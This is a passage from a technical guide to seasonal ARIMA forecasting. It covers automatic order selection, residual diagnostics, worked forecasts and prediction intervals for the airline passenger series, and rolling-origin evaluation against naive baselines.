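The case for a seasonal MA term is fairly strong, but the choice between an MA and an AR term at lag 1 is close. That choice still affects the forecasts. After a month that comes in 10 per cent above its forecast, the airline model, which uses the MA term, raises its forecasts for the following months by 6.0 per cent, while the version with the AR term raises them by about 7.5 per cent.

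All these models have the same d and D, which the comparison requires. BYU-Idaho's *Seasonal ARIMA Models* shows how misleading it can be to ignore this. It fits several models to monthly sales at US general merchandise stores, including these three:

| Model | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMA(0,1,2)(0,1,2)12 | −3031.17 | 6074.33 |
| SARIMA(1,1,2)(1,1,2)12 | −3030.99 | 6077.98 |
| SARIMA(1,0,2)(0,1,2)12 | −3038.77 | 6091.54 |

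The AICs in the top two rows can be compared with each other, and the larger model's two extra AR terms don't improve the fit enough to offset their penalty. R automatically selected the model in the bottom row, although its AIC is much higher. That model has one fewer ordinary difference, so its AIC covers one more month. With sales in millions of dollars and a shock variance of about 1.26 million, the extra month adds about 17 to the AIC, which is almost the entire gap.

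### The Hyndman-Khandakar search

An analyst can score a few candidates by hand, but a business with a thousand products needs software to do it. Hyndman and Khandakar's procedure searches as follows:

1. Fix D with the Canova-Hansen test, then d with repeated KPSS tests. The forecast package now chooses D by seasonal strength instead.
2. Fit four starting models with those differences: SARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1), SARIMA(0,d,0)(0,D,0), SARIMA(1,d,0)(1,D,0) and SARIMA(0,d,1)(0,D,1). Include a constant if d + D is at most 1.
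3. Take the model with the lowest score as the current model.
4. Try up to seventeen neighbours. Eight change one of p, q, P and Q by 1, four change p and q together, four change P and Q together, and one adds or removes the constant.
5. Move to a neighbour as soon as one has a lower score, and repeat step 4 from there. Stop when no neighbour has a lower score.

The procedure rejects models that break the 1.001 limit on roots and models whose estimation fails. Hyndman and Khandakar reason that a model that is difficult to fit is probably wrong for the data. The search always returns a model, because the starting model with no AR or MA terms has no roots to check.

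For the logged airline series, the airline model is one of the four starting models and has the lowest AICc of them. Only ten of its seventeen neighbours can be tried, because p and P are already zero and cannot be lowered, and the search does not include a constant after two differences. None of the ten has a lower AICc, so the search stops after 14 models.

A full search would be much larger. Hyndman and Khandakar count 480 possible models when p and q can go up to 3 and P and Q up to 1, including the choices of differencing and whether to add a constant. Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Functions for Time Series and Linear Models*, list wider current defaults of up to 5 for p and q and up to 2 for P and Q, with the stepwise search stopping after 94 models. The full search also requires that p + q + P + Q not exceed 5. With both orders of differencing already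 fixed, that leaves it 96 models to fit.

The stepwise search can miss the best-scoring model because it stops at the first one that beats all its neighbours. For example, it can miss a model in which a second MA term helps only alongside a second seasonal MA term, because no single step adds both. By default, the search also uses CSS scores for long series and long seasonal periods, which can change the ranking of candidates with similar scores.

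Hyndman and colleagues recommend turning off both shortcuts when forecasting a single series with time to spare. That suits a retailer's forecast of total monthly revenue, where a few extra seconds of computing don't matter. It makes less sense when forecasting sales of every product in every shop, especially as a lower AICc doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

### Selection software in official statistics

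Gómez and Maravall built automatic selection into TRAMO-SEATS, a pair of programs that statistical agencies use to model and seasonally adjust official series. The method estimates the shocks from a long autoregression, as statsmodels does for its starting values, and then scores each candidate with ordinary regressions, which are much faster than a likelihood search. According to Hyndman and Khandakar, it searches for the model with the lowest BIC, so it tends to choose fewer terms than it would using AICc.

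X-13ARIMA-SEATS, the US Census Bureau's successor to X-12-ARIMA, has an automatic procedure based on TRAMO's. Both programs can also test for outliers, trading-day effects and Easter effects while they choose the orders, which helps with series that Easter affects, such as the airline data. The Hyndman-Khandakar search includes such effects only if the analyst supplies them as regressors.

### When a larger search forecasts worse

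Searching a wider set of models can make the forecasts worse, even though it never makes the best score worse. Hyndman and Khandakar report that exponential smoothing, with 30 possible models, forecast the seasonal series of the M3 competition better than ARIMA, which has many more. In *It's time to move from what to why* (2001), Hyndman suggested that choosing from a larger set adds uncertainty, and that the smaller set may already be rich enough for nearly all business and economic series.

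A search over many terms is likely to find some that improve the fit only by chance. In a long series, a term that the model doesn't need still lowers AIC about 16 per cent of the time. If a search tries ten such terms and their effects are independent, at least one will lower AIC about 82 per cent of the time. For BIC with 131 observations, the figures are about 3 and 24 per cent. Each unneeded coefficient raises the variance of next month's forecast error by a fraction of roughly 1/n, where n is the number of observations. That is less than 1 per cent with 131 observations but more than 4 per cent with 23, and the increase is larger if the search chose the term because it happened to fit well.

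Petropoulos and colleagues tested limits of 1 to 8 on the total order, p + q + P + Q, using 50,045 monthly series from the M, M3 and M4 forecasting competitions. For each limit, they searched every model within it and forecast 18 months ahead. They measured accuracy with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average absolute error by that of the seasonal naive forecast on past data. They also used an interval score, which penalises wide intervals and intervals that miss the actual value. Lower scores are better on both measures.

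| Maximum total order | Models | MASE | Interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.962 | 8.97 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 8.73 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.933 | 8.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 8.76 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.932 | 8.80 | 16 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 9.11 | 255 |

Point forecasts were most accurate with a maximum order of 4, and intervals with a maximum of 2. The results support Hyndman's argument, but the effect is small. Raising the limit from 4 to 8 made MASE only about 1 per cent worse, whereas lowering it to 1, which excludes even the airline model, made MASE about 3 per cent worse. The choice among well-fitting models also mattered little. When the limit rose from 4 to 5, the selected model changed for 47 per cent of the series, but average accuracy stayed almost the same.

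Computing time is a stronger reason to limit the search. At these speeds, 10,000 products would take about 2.4 hours of processor time with a maximum order of 3 and about 45 hours with a maximum of 5. Seasonal orders account for most of the increase, because each seasonal term adds a full year of lags to the calculation.

The same researchers also tested a smaller set of exponential smoothing models on Walmart's daily sales of individual products in individual shops. Cutting the number of candidate models from six to four reduced computing time by 31 per cent and left the average error almost unchanged, at 0.714 instead of 0.713. They estimated that a large retailer producing a billion forecasts would save about $2,600 each time it ran them. Because the test didn't use ARIMA models, it supports small ARIMA searches only indirectly.

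### Checking the residuals

Automatic selection finds the best-scoring candidate, but all the candidates may be poor. Freie Universität Berlin's *ARIMA modelling in Python* therefore checks whether the selected model's residuals look like white noise, and advises trying a modified model if they don't. The analyst plots the residuals over time, plots their ACF, and tests the autocorrelations as a group.

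The usual test is the Ljung-Box statistic:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ r(k)²/(n − k), summed over lags k = 1 to h

Here n is the number of residuals, r(k) is their autocorrelation at lag k, and h is the number of lags tested. If the model has captured all the autocorrelation, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with h − (p + q + P + Q) degrees of freedom, where the Q in brackets is the seasonal MA order. The subtraction corrects for fitting the coefficients, which makes the residuals look more random than the shocks are. Version 8.21 of the forecast package corrected its degrees of freedom, according to CRAN's change log, so older versions can give different p-values.

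For the airline model, the test in R covers 24 lags with 22 degrees of freedom and gives a Q of about 26.4. This is below the 5 per cent critical value of 33.9, so there is no clear evidence of autocorrelation left in the residuals.

A test over many lags can miss an important autocorrelation at a single lag. An autocorrelation of 0.25 at lag 12 is well outside the ±0.17 band and adds about 9 to Q. If the other 23 lags contribute about 21, which would be normal, Q is 30 and the model passes. The analyst should therefore check the seasonal lags in the ACF as well as the overall result.

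If the series is short, the test may stop before the first seasonal lag. For seasonal data, the forecast package normally tests 2m lags or a fifth of the length of the series, whichever is smaller. With three years of monthly sales, that is only 7 lags, and the test doesn't include lag 12 until there are five years of data.

**A spike at the seasonal lag** usually means that the model lacks a seasonal term. Wolfram's *Investigate Time Series Model Residuals* fits a non-seasonal model to monthly accidental deaths in the United States and finds correlation left in the residuals at lag 12. A seasonal model removes it and scores better. If the model already includes a seasonal difference, a negative spike suggests adding a seasonal MA term and a positive one suggests a seasonal AR term. A spike at lag 1 or 2 is a reason to add another short-lag term. An isolated spike at a lag with no obvious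 meaning, such as 7 in monthly data, is more likely to be due to chance, and adding a term to remove it risks the selection error described above.

**Changing variance.** Penn State's river model passed the autocorrelation tests, but the spread of its residuals changed with the fitted values. The options in the course notes are to ignore the problem, transform the data, or use an ARCH model, which lets the variance of each shock depend on the size of recent ones. A logarithm or square root is the natural choice when the spread grows with the level, as it often does in sales. An ARCH model is better when calm and volatile periods alternate regardless of the level. Ignoring the problem may do little harm to point forecasts, but the intervals will be too narrow in volatile periods and too wide in calm ones. Some of the river model's intervals included negative flows, which a logarithm would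 have prevented.

With 131 normally distributed residuals, the chance that any is more than three standard deviations from zero is only about 30 per cent, so the analyst should investigate a value that large, looking first for a data error and then for an event such as a strike, a stock shortage or a promotion. Adding AR or MA terms to fit a single unusual month is a mistake, because they would carry its effect into other months. In the airline series, the residuals for March and April 1960, when Easter moved, are typically about two and a half standard deviations from zero, and the remedy is to add an Easter regressor.

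### Clean residuals and forecast accuracy

White-noise residuals show that the model has left no obvious linear pattern in the past data unexplained, but the remaining errors may still be large. A random walk fitted to a share price can pass the Ljung-Box test even though its forecast is just the latest price. The residuals are one-month-ahead forecast errors, calculated from the same data used to estimate the coefficients, so they provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead and none about whether the pattern will continue.

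Passing the residual check isn't a demanding standard either, since Makridakis and Hibon observe that analysts can nearly always find some model with random residuals. They also tested whether accurate forecasts require random residuals, using the 1,001 series of the original M competition. After removing the seasonal pattern, they fitted the same small model to every series without looking at autocorrelations or checking residuals. An AR(1), an AR(2) and an ARMA(1,1), each applied to every series, forecast at least as accurately as models chosen for each series by the Box-Jenkins method. Pure MA models did worse at short horizons.

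Residual checks are still useful despite their result, which is an average over many series. Seasonal adjustment had also already removed the pattern that a poorly chosen SARIMA model is most likely to miss. For a single important series, a large spike at lag 12 is still a good reason to change the model. MathWorks' *Check Fit of Multiplicative ARIMA Model*, which uses the airline series, checks the model's assumptions with residual plots and separately checks its predictions against data left out of the fitting.

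## Producing forecasts and prediction intervals

Once the orders are chosen and the coefficients estimated, forecasting takes only arithmetic. The software applies the model equation past the end of the data, one month at a time. It then calculates a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent.

### The forecast recursion

The equation for a future month includes values and shocks that nobody has observed yet. Future shocks average zero and can't be predicted, so the forecaster sets them to zero. The forecaster also replaces future values with their own forecasts and past shocks with the residuals. For January 1961, the airline model gives

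y(Jan 61) = y(Dec 60) + y(Jan 60) − y(Dec 59) + θε(Dec 60) + Θε(Jan 60) + θΘε(Dec 59)

Without the shock terms, the forecast is 432 × 417/405, or about 444.8 thousand passengers. This is the December 1960 figure increased by 3 per cent, the rise from December 1959 to January 1960.

The shock terms need coefficients and residuals. Stoffer's fit in R has θ = −0.4018 and Θ = −0.5569. Applying the model with those coefficients to the 144 monthly figures, which SAS lists in full, gives the three residuals in this table:

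| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| y(Dec 60) | ln 432 | 6.0684 |
| y(Jan 60) | ln 417 | 6.0331 |
| −y(Dec 59) | −ln 405 | −6.0039 |
| θε(Dec 60) | −0.4018 × −0.0150 | 0.0060 |
| Θε(Jan 60) | −0.5569 × −0.0042 | 0.0023 |
| θΘε(Dec 59) | 0.2238 × 0.0186 | 0.0042 |
| **Forecast** | | **6.1101** |

The exponential of 6.1101 is 450.4, so the forecast is about 450,400 passengers. The shock terms raise the forecast 1.3 per cent above that of the simple rule. The largest contribution comes from December 1960, when traffic was about 1.5 per cent below its one-month forecast. The model adds back 40 per cent of that shortfall as temporary.

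February's equation needs a value for January 1961, so the forecast of 6.1101 goes in its place. The January 1961 shock is zero, and the February 1960 residual is −0.0160:

6.1101 + 5.9687 − 6.0331 + (−0.5569 × −0.0160) + (0.2238 × −0.0042) = 6.0537

That is about 425,700 passengers. The same steps give the rest of the year, in thousands:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
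|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 426 | 479 | 492 | 509 | 583 | 670 | 667 | 558 | 497 | 430 | 477 |

The July forecast is 670,000, compared with 622,000 from the seasonal naive method. The forecasts for March and April are less trustworthy because Easter fell 15 days earlier in 1961 than in 1960, and the model partly repeats the 1960 timing.

The choice among the documented fits makes little difference here. Using the older SAS least-squares fit, which has a Θ of −0.613, changes the January forecast by less than 0.1 per cent.

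### The long-run shape of the forecasts

The residuals drop out of the forecast equation as the horizon grows. In the airline model, the December 1960 residual last appears in the forecast for January 1962. After that, the differencing and the constant determine the path of the forecasts, and the effect of any AR terms fades.

| d | D | Without a constant | With a constant | Prediction interval |
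|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Zero | The mean | Levels off |
| 1 | 0 | A flat line | A straight line | Keeps widening |
| 2 | 0 | A straight line | A quadratic curve | Widens faster |
| 0 | 1 | A repeating season on a flat line | A repeating season on a straight line | Keeps widening |
| 1 | 1 | A repeating season on a straight line | A repeating season on a quadratic curve | Widens faster |

Forecasts can level off unintentionally when a model lacks a constant. According to Hyndman and Khandakar, R's standard *arima* function can include a mean only when the model uses no differencing. If a growing firm's sales need one difference, the function's forecasts therefore level off. The *Arima* function in the forecast package can add a constant so that they keep rising.

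For the airline series, the long-run forecast path is a straight line in logarithms, so traffic grows by a constant percentage. From January 1962, every forecast is 10.1 per cent above the one for the same month a year earlier. That rate would multiply traffic by 2.6 in ten years, and the model has no term that would slow growth as the market matured.

The growth rate also depends on recent surprises. A single month 10 per cent above its forecast raises the forecast for ten years later by more than 30 per cent. This risk is smaller over the next few months, because the forecasts depend mostly on the current level and on actual figures from the same months last year. Beyond 12 months, a model with a seasonal difference uses its own forecasts in place of those figures.

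A stationary model has the opposite weakness, because its forecasts more than a few months ahead barely reflect current conditions. Both kinds of model are therefore better suited to forecasting the next few months than the next few years.

### From ψ weights to an interval

The forecast sets future shocks to zero, so those shocks are what make it wrong. If the last observation is in month n, the error h months ahead is

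ε(n+h) + ψ1ε(n+h−1) + … + ψ(h−1)ε(n+1)

The weight ψj is the effect that a shock still has on the series j months later. Shocks in different months are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

v(h) = σ²[1 + ψ1² + … + ψ(h−1)²]

If the shocks are normal, the 95 per cent interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96√v(h).

The derivation in *ARIMA models* finds the weights by matching the powers of B on each side of the model equation. For the airline model, the weights satisfy

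(1 − B)(1 − B^12)(1 + ψ1B + ψ2B² + …) = (1 + θB)(1 + ΘB^12)

Dividing by the two differences separates the level from the season:

1 + ψ1B + ψ2B² + … = [1 + (1 + θ)(B + B² + …)] × [1 + (1 + Θ)(B^12 + B^24 + …)]

The weights ψ1 to ψ11 therefore all equal 1 + θ, the lasting part of each shock. At lag 12 the seasonal bracket adds its first term, so ψ12 is (1 + θ) + (1 + Θ).

With θ = −0.4, the variance 12 months ahead is σ²(1 + 11 × 0.6²) = 4.96σ². The table compares this with other models, each measured in units of its own σ²:

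| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.6 | 1 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Seasonal naive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random walk | 1 | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Airline model, θ = −0.4, Θ = −0.56 | 1 | 1.72 | 4.96 | 14.25 |

The AR(1) forecast variance levels off at the variance of the series, as the University of New Mexico's *ARIMA models* notes for models without differencing. The seasonal naive variance stays at σ² for a full year, but this doesn't make the method more accurate. Its σ is usually larger because the method doesn't use any data since the same season last year.

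With σ = 0.037, the airline model's 95 per cent interval on the log scale is the forecast plus or minus 0.073 one month ahead and plus or minus 0.162 12 months ahead. On the original passenger scale, the interval runs from 0.93 to 1.075 times the forecast one month ahead and from about 0.85 to 1.175 times the forecast 12 months ahead.

The interval's width at longer horizons depends on θ as well as σ. In an example from NAG (2016), a publisher of numerical software, the model has the same two MA terms and no constant, and the standard errors rise from 0.0374 at one month to 0.0915 at twelve. Each extra month adds about 45 per cent of the one-month variance, which implies a θ of about −0.33. The one-month error is close to the airline model's, but the 12-month error is about 11 per cent larger because more of each shock is permanent.

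The formula also helps in judging whether a large forecast error is unusual. *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of Air Passengers* fits the airline model to data up to 1958 and forecasts the next 24 months with an average error of 8.5 per cent. With the coefficients above, the formula implies an average error of about 7 per cent over 24 months, so the result is not a sign that the model failed, even though the error is much larger than the typical one-month error.

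MathWorks' *Forecast Multiplicative ARIMA Model* extends the airline forecasts to 60 months. With its estimates (θ = −0.377, Θ = −0.572 and a shock variance of 0.00126), the interval for the last month runs from 0.51 to 1.94 times the forecast. A range that wide would help little in deciding how many aircraft to buy.

### Undoing the logarithm

The plain exponential of a logged forecast gives the median, the value that actual traffic is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The mean is higher, because taking exponentials stretches the upper half of the distribution more than the lower half. If the errors are normal in logarithms,

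mean = exp[forecast + v(h)/2]

The correction raises the January 1961 forecast from 450,400 to 450,700 and the December forecast from 477,200 to about 478,900. *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of Air Passengers* writes the correction as σ²/2. For forecasts more than one month ahead, this is correct only if σ² is the variance of the whole forecast error, and that variance grows with the horizon.

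These corrections are small because airline traffic was fairly predictable. For a slow-selling product with the same θ but a shock standard deviation of 0.3 in logarithms, the mean forecast would be about 5 per cent above the median at one month and 25 per cent above it at 12 months.

The choice between the mean and the median depends on how the forecast will be used. A retailer that adds up sales forecasts for many products needs the mean forecasts, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means, and medians generally don't add up this way. The median minimises the expected absolute error, so it is the right forecast to use when accuracy is measured with MASE.

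Interval ends need no correction. The exponential preserves order, so actual traffic exceeds the converted limit exactly when its logarithm exceeds the original limit. SAS's *Seasonal Model for the Airline Series* therefore adds half the variance to the point forecast but takes the plain exponential of each limit. The resulting intervals, in thousands of passengers, are lopsided:

| Month in 1961 | Median forecast | 95% interval |
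|---|---|---|
| January | 450 | 419 to 484 |
| July | 670 | 589 to 762 |
| December | 477 | 406 to 561 |

Minitab's *Example of Forecast with Best ARIMA Model for a seasonal model* appears to follow the same convention for a different airline series. Its first forecast is 16,822,664 passengers, with limits of 16,227,242 and 17,434,097. Averaging the logarithms of the limits and exponentiating the result gives a value about 2,800 lower than the forecast. Half the forecast variance on the log scale accounts for the difference. Anyone comparing output from two packages should check which of them applies the correction.

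### Why intervals are often too narrow

The variance formula accounts only for future shocks. It treats the coefficients, the shock variance and the form of the model as known, although all three come from the same limited data.

For the airline series, uncertainty about the coefficients has little effect on the prediction intervals. SAS's standard error for θ is 0.080. Averaging the 12-month forecast variance over that uncertainty widens the interval by less than 1 per cent, because values of θ that make it wider are nearly offset by values that make it narrower.

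Estimating σ is a larger problem in short series. For the airline model, Stata divides the sum of squares by the 131 observations and gets an estimate of 0.0367, while SAS subtracts the two coefficients, divides by 129 and gets 0.0370. With three years of data, the divisors are 23 and 21, and the estimates differ by nearly 5 per cent. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small when σ is uncertain, and with 21 degrees of freedom it should be about 2.08. Using the smaller divisor and the larger multiplier would make the interval about 11 per cent wider.

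The choice of model can matter more. The data support the airline model only slightly more than the version with an AR term at lag 1, but the AR version's 12-month interval is about 20 per cent wider. Searching through many candidates adds a further bias, because the selected model's residuals tend to be too small.

Hyndman and Khandakar's forecasts of annual US electricity generation differ far more. They fitted an exponential smoothing model and an ARIMA model to the same 55 years of data, and describe the errors on past data as very similar. These are the 95 per cent intervals, in billions of kilowatt-hours:

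| | Typical past error | Interval for 2004 | Interval for 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(2,1,2) with a constant | 45 | 3,876 to 4,062 | 4,172 to 4,887 |
| Exponential smoothing | 52 | 3,702 to 4,098 | 3,012 to 5,730 |

The smoothing model's interval for 2013 is 3.8 times as wide as the ARIMA model's. Its trend can change from year to year, while the ARIMA model has a fixed average growth rate. Its errors also scale with the level of generation, which was highest at the end of the series. Past one-year errors are little help in judging whether the trend will change over a decade, so a planner who looked at only one of these intervals would misjudge how much is known. The comparison also shows that an interval can be too wide if the model allows for changes that never happen, and needless differencing has the same effect.

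Assuming normally distributed shocks makes prediction intervals too narrow mainly at high coverage levels. If the shocks actually follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, very large shocks are more common. For a forecast one month ahead, the correct 95 per cent limits are then 1.99 standard deviations from the forecast instead of 1.96, a small difference. The 99 per cent limits should be at 3.12 instead of 2.58, about 21 per cent further out. A shop that used the normal distribution to set its safety stock to run out only once in 200 months would therefore hold too little, even if its 95 per cent intervals looked accurate.

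All these calculations also assume that future shocks will resemble past ones, so an interval based on five quiet years of fan sales does not allow for a new competitor or the loss of a major customer.

### Simulated, resampled and conformal intervals

Simulation can produce prediction intervals without the variance formula. The software draws a random shock for each future month and runs the recursion with those shocks instead of zeros to produce one simulated path. After several thousand paths, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated values for each month form the 95 per cent interval. Hyndman and Khandakar used 5,000 paths for an exponential smoothing model that had no interval formula, and the procedure works equally well for ARIMA models.

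With normal shocks and fixed coefficients, simulation gives the same interval as the formula, apart from random variation. But simulation also lets the forecaster relax these assumptions. To account for estimation error, the forecaster can draw new coefficients for each path according to their estimated uncertainty. To account for uncertainty about the orders, the forecaster can generate some paths from the MA version of the airline model and others from the AR version.

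Resampling, also called bootstrapping, draws the shocks from the model's past residuals instead of a normal distribution. This preserves any skewness and the observed frequency of large surprises. Fitting tends to make the residuals smaller than the true shocks, so the forecaster can scale them up slightly before drawing. But a sample of only 23 residuals contains almost no information about a one-in-100 event. Resampling also ignores the month in which each residual occurred. In the airline series, a surprise caused by Easter's changing date could be drawn for any month instead of only March or April.

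Conformal intervals are based on forecast errors from data the model had not seen. For an interval 12 months ahead, the forecaster makes 12-month-ahead forecasts from many past dates and ranks their absolute errors from smallest to largest. With k errors, the half-width of a 95 per cent interval is the error whose rank is 0.95(k + 1), with the rank rounded up to a whole number. The method does not require normal shocks or a correct model, because the errors already include the effects of poor coefficients and badly chosen orders.

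Conformal intervals need more data than many businesses have. A 95 per cent interval needs at least 19 past forecast errors, and with exactly 19 its half-width is the largest absolute error. Collecting errors from 19 consecutive 12-month-ahead forecasts takes 30 months of held-out data, and because the forecasts overlap, they provide only two or three independent tests. The coverage guarantee also requires the next error to be equally likely to take any rank among the past ones, which fails if the series becomes more volatile. The method is therefore more practical for forecasting next month's sales than next year's, and for retailers that can pool percentage errors across many similar products.

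### Totals over several months

Many decisions depend on a total, such as sales over a three-month delivery time or revenue for a budget year. The forecast of the total is the sum of the monthly mean forecasts, but adding the limits of the monthly prediction intervals does not generally give the correct interval for the total.

Errors in neighbouring months tend to have the same sign, because they share shocks. If January 1961 comes in above its forecast, the airline model implies that about 60 per cent of the surprise will still be there in February. The covariance between the errors h and k months ahead, with h smaller than k, is

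σ²[ψ(k−h) + ψ1ψ(k−h+1) + … + ψ(h−1)ψ(k−1)]

In the airline forecast, the errors for the first two months have a covariance of 0.6σ² and a correlation of about 0.51. The forecast error variance of a total is the sum of the monthly error variances plus twice the covariance for each pair of months.

Over three months, the monthly variances add up to 4.08σ² and the covariances add another 4.32σ². A forecaster who ignores the covariances therefore underestimates the variance by half. Adding up the lower limits and the upper limits makes the opposite mistake, because it assumes that every month will be at the same extreme at once. The table shows the approximate 95 per cent range for the airline model, treating the months as equal in size:

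| Total | Ignoring covariances | With covariances | Adding up the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | ±4.9% | ±7.0% | ±8.4% |
| 12 months | ±3.6% | ±10.0% | ±12.2% |

The forecasts for 1961 add up to about 6.24 million passengers, 9 per cent more than the 5.71 million in 1960. Taking into account the covariances between forecast errors, the range for the 1961 total is about 5.6 million to 6.9 million. Ignoring them would narrow the range to about 6.0 million to 6.5 million and wrongly make a fall in traffic from 1960 look almost impossible.

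The covariance formula is exact for a total of the modelled values, but the airline model works in logarithms, so applying the formula to total passengers requires an approximation. Simulating paths avoids this. The software converts each path to passenger numbers and adds up its months, then takes percentiles of the totals across all paths. Each path has the right correlations because the same shocks run through all its months. The paths can also be used to estimate probabilities that monthly intervals don't give, such as the chance that traffic exceeds 700,000 in at least one month of the summer.

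## Testing the model as a baseline

A baseline is a cheap forecast that a business compares with more expensive ones. Suppose a retailer uses the seasonal naive forecast and spends $80,000 a year holding safety stock, in proportion to its typical forecast error. A SARIMA model would cut that error by 30 per cent, and a forecasting service that costs $20,000 a year would cut it by 35 per cent. Compared with the seasonal naive forecast, the service saves $28,000 a year and seems worth buying. Compared with the SARIMA model, it saves only $4,000, which is less than its fee. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing a method against reasonable alternatives, in the situation where people will use it.

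Before a SARIMA model is used as a baseline, it must beat the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last year's figures. Very little can go wrong with a forecast this simple, so if the SARIMA model loses to it across many series, the analyst should suspect a faulty set-up or too little history. A new method that beats a SARIMA model with these problems may still be worse than the seasonal naive forecast.

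Sophisticated methods sometimes fail this test. *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seasonal naive forecast beats five time-series foundation models on GIFT-Eval, a public set of forecasting tests. Foundation models are large neural networks trained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. The paper also notes that the seasonal naive forecast does badly when seasonality is weak. For such series, the plain naive forecast is a better minimum standard. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that if a series is a random walk, any method that beats the naive forecast does so by luck.

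### Running a rolling-origin test

A rolling-origin test repeats the forecasting routine at several past dates and compares each forecast with what happened next. The origin is the date of the last observation the model may use.

1. **Fix the horizon.** A shop that orders in June for August needs to know its errors two months ahead. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends test periods as long as the horizon in actual use.
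2. **Choose the origins.** With only one, an outlier or level shift can make a poor model look best, as Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns. Twelve consecutive monthly origins test the model at every time of year.
3. **Refit or update at each origin.** Refitting estimates the coefficients again. Updating keeps the old coefficients but adds the new observations.
4. **Use only what was known at the time.** This applies to every step that learns from the data, including the choice of transformation and orders.
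5. **Score each horizon separately.** An average over all horizons can hide a method that is good at one month and poor at six.
6. **Compare paired errors.** Subtract one method's error from the other's for the same series, origin and horizon, then examine the differences across series.

The number of origins depends on the length of the series. An example in *Expanding window approach* starts with 120 months of data, forecasts 18 months ahead, and spaces the origins so that the test periods don't overlap. The airline series has 144 months, so that design would allow only one origin. A three-month horizon would allow eight separate test periods, or 22 overlapping ones if the origin moved forward one month at a time.

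Hewamalage and colleagues describe refitting as the usual practice for ARIMA, but it can be slow. At the speed Petropoulos and colleagues measured with a maximum total order of 3, testing 10,000 products at 12 origins would take about 28 hours of processor time. Choosing the orders once, before the first origin, and then re-estimating only the coefficients would take less time. The test should follow whichever routine the business will use.

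The training data can either grow with each forecast origin or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest months. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses a growing window, which most practitioners prefer for short series. A growing window suits SARIMA models because they need several years of data to estimate a seasonal MA term.

Future information can enter a test by accident. An analyst might estimate the Box-Cox λ from the whole series before splitting it, or fill a gap using later months. *Forecasting competitions*, a textbook chapter on comparing methods, says that a model that uses weather should receive the weather forecast available at the origin, because the actual weather would make the model look too accurate. In R, the function described in R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation* applies the user's forecasting function to successive parts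 of the series. The analyst should put the transformation and order selection inside the forecasting function so that both run again at each origin.

If the analyst uses held-out errors to choose the orders, those errors no longer provide a fair test of the chosen model. TempusBench therefore chooses each method's settings on one period and measures that method's accuracy on a later one.

Comparing two methods product by product removes much of the noise from some products being harder to forecast than others. Suppose a new method lowers the average scaled error by 0.02 across 200 products, and the differences between the two methods' errors have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√200 = 0.014, so the gain is only 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. A heatwave that affects many products at once would make the result even less certain.

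### Three origins in the airline series

The table shows how well the airline model predicted passenger numbers three months ahead from July, August and September 1960. Figures are in thousands of passengers, with absolute errors in brackets.

| Origin | Month forecast | Actual | Airline model | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | August | 606 | 626 (20) | 559 (47) |
| July | September | 508 | 523 (15) | 463 (45) |
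| July | October | 461 | 459 (2) | 407 (54) |
| August | September | 508 | 513 (5) | 463 (45) |
| August | October | 461 | 450 (11) | 407 (54) |
| August | November | 390 | 396 (6) | 362 (28) |
| September | October | 461 | 448 (13) | 407 (54) |
| September | November | 390 | 394 (4) | 362 (28) |
| September | December | 432 | 438 (6) | 405 (27) |

To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses Stoffer's coefficients from the full series and updates the model without refitting it. A strict test would estimate the coefficients only from data up to each forecast origin, but leaving out the last few of the 131 double differences should change the forecasts very little.

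The next table averages the errors by horizon and adds a simple growth rule. The rule raises last year's figure for the target month by the latest annual growth rate. For forecasts made from July, for example, it multiplies every 1959 figure by 622/548. This rule is the airline model without its MA terms.

| Mean absolute error | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline model | 12.7 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
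| Growth rule | 16.3 | 14.8 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| Seasonal naive | 48.7 | 42.3 | 36.3 | 42.4 |

The airline model's error is 79 per cent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, but only about 25 per cent lower than the growth rule's. Most of the gain over the seasonal naive forecast therefore comes from allowing for growth, so the growth rule is a useful second check for a series with a strong trend.

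Three origins are too few for a firm conclusion. The airline model's errors shrink as the horizon lengthens, which is probably chance, because its forecast variance should grow. The nine errors also cover only five different months, and October appears three times.

### Measuring the errors

An average error of 9,100 passengers can't be compared with one of 40 fans, so forecasters usually scale the errors. In the formulas below, y is the actual value, f is the forecast, and each mean covers all the forecasts being scored.

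MASE = mean of |y − f| / A, where A is the mean of |y(t) − y(t−m)| in the training data

RMSSE = √(mean of (y − f)² / S), where S is the mean of [y(t) − y(t−m)]² in the training data

sMAPE = mean of 200|y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in 2006, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, is its squared-error counterpart. Here, both measures scale errors by the seasonal naive forecast's past errors. The M5 forecasting competition scaled RMSSE by the plain naive forecast's errors instead, so its RMSSE figures aren't comparable with the ones here.

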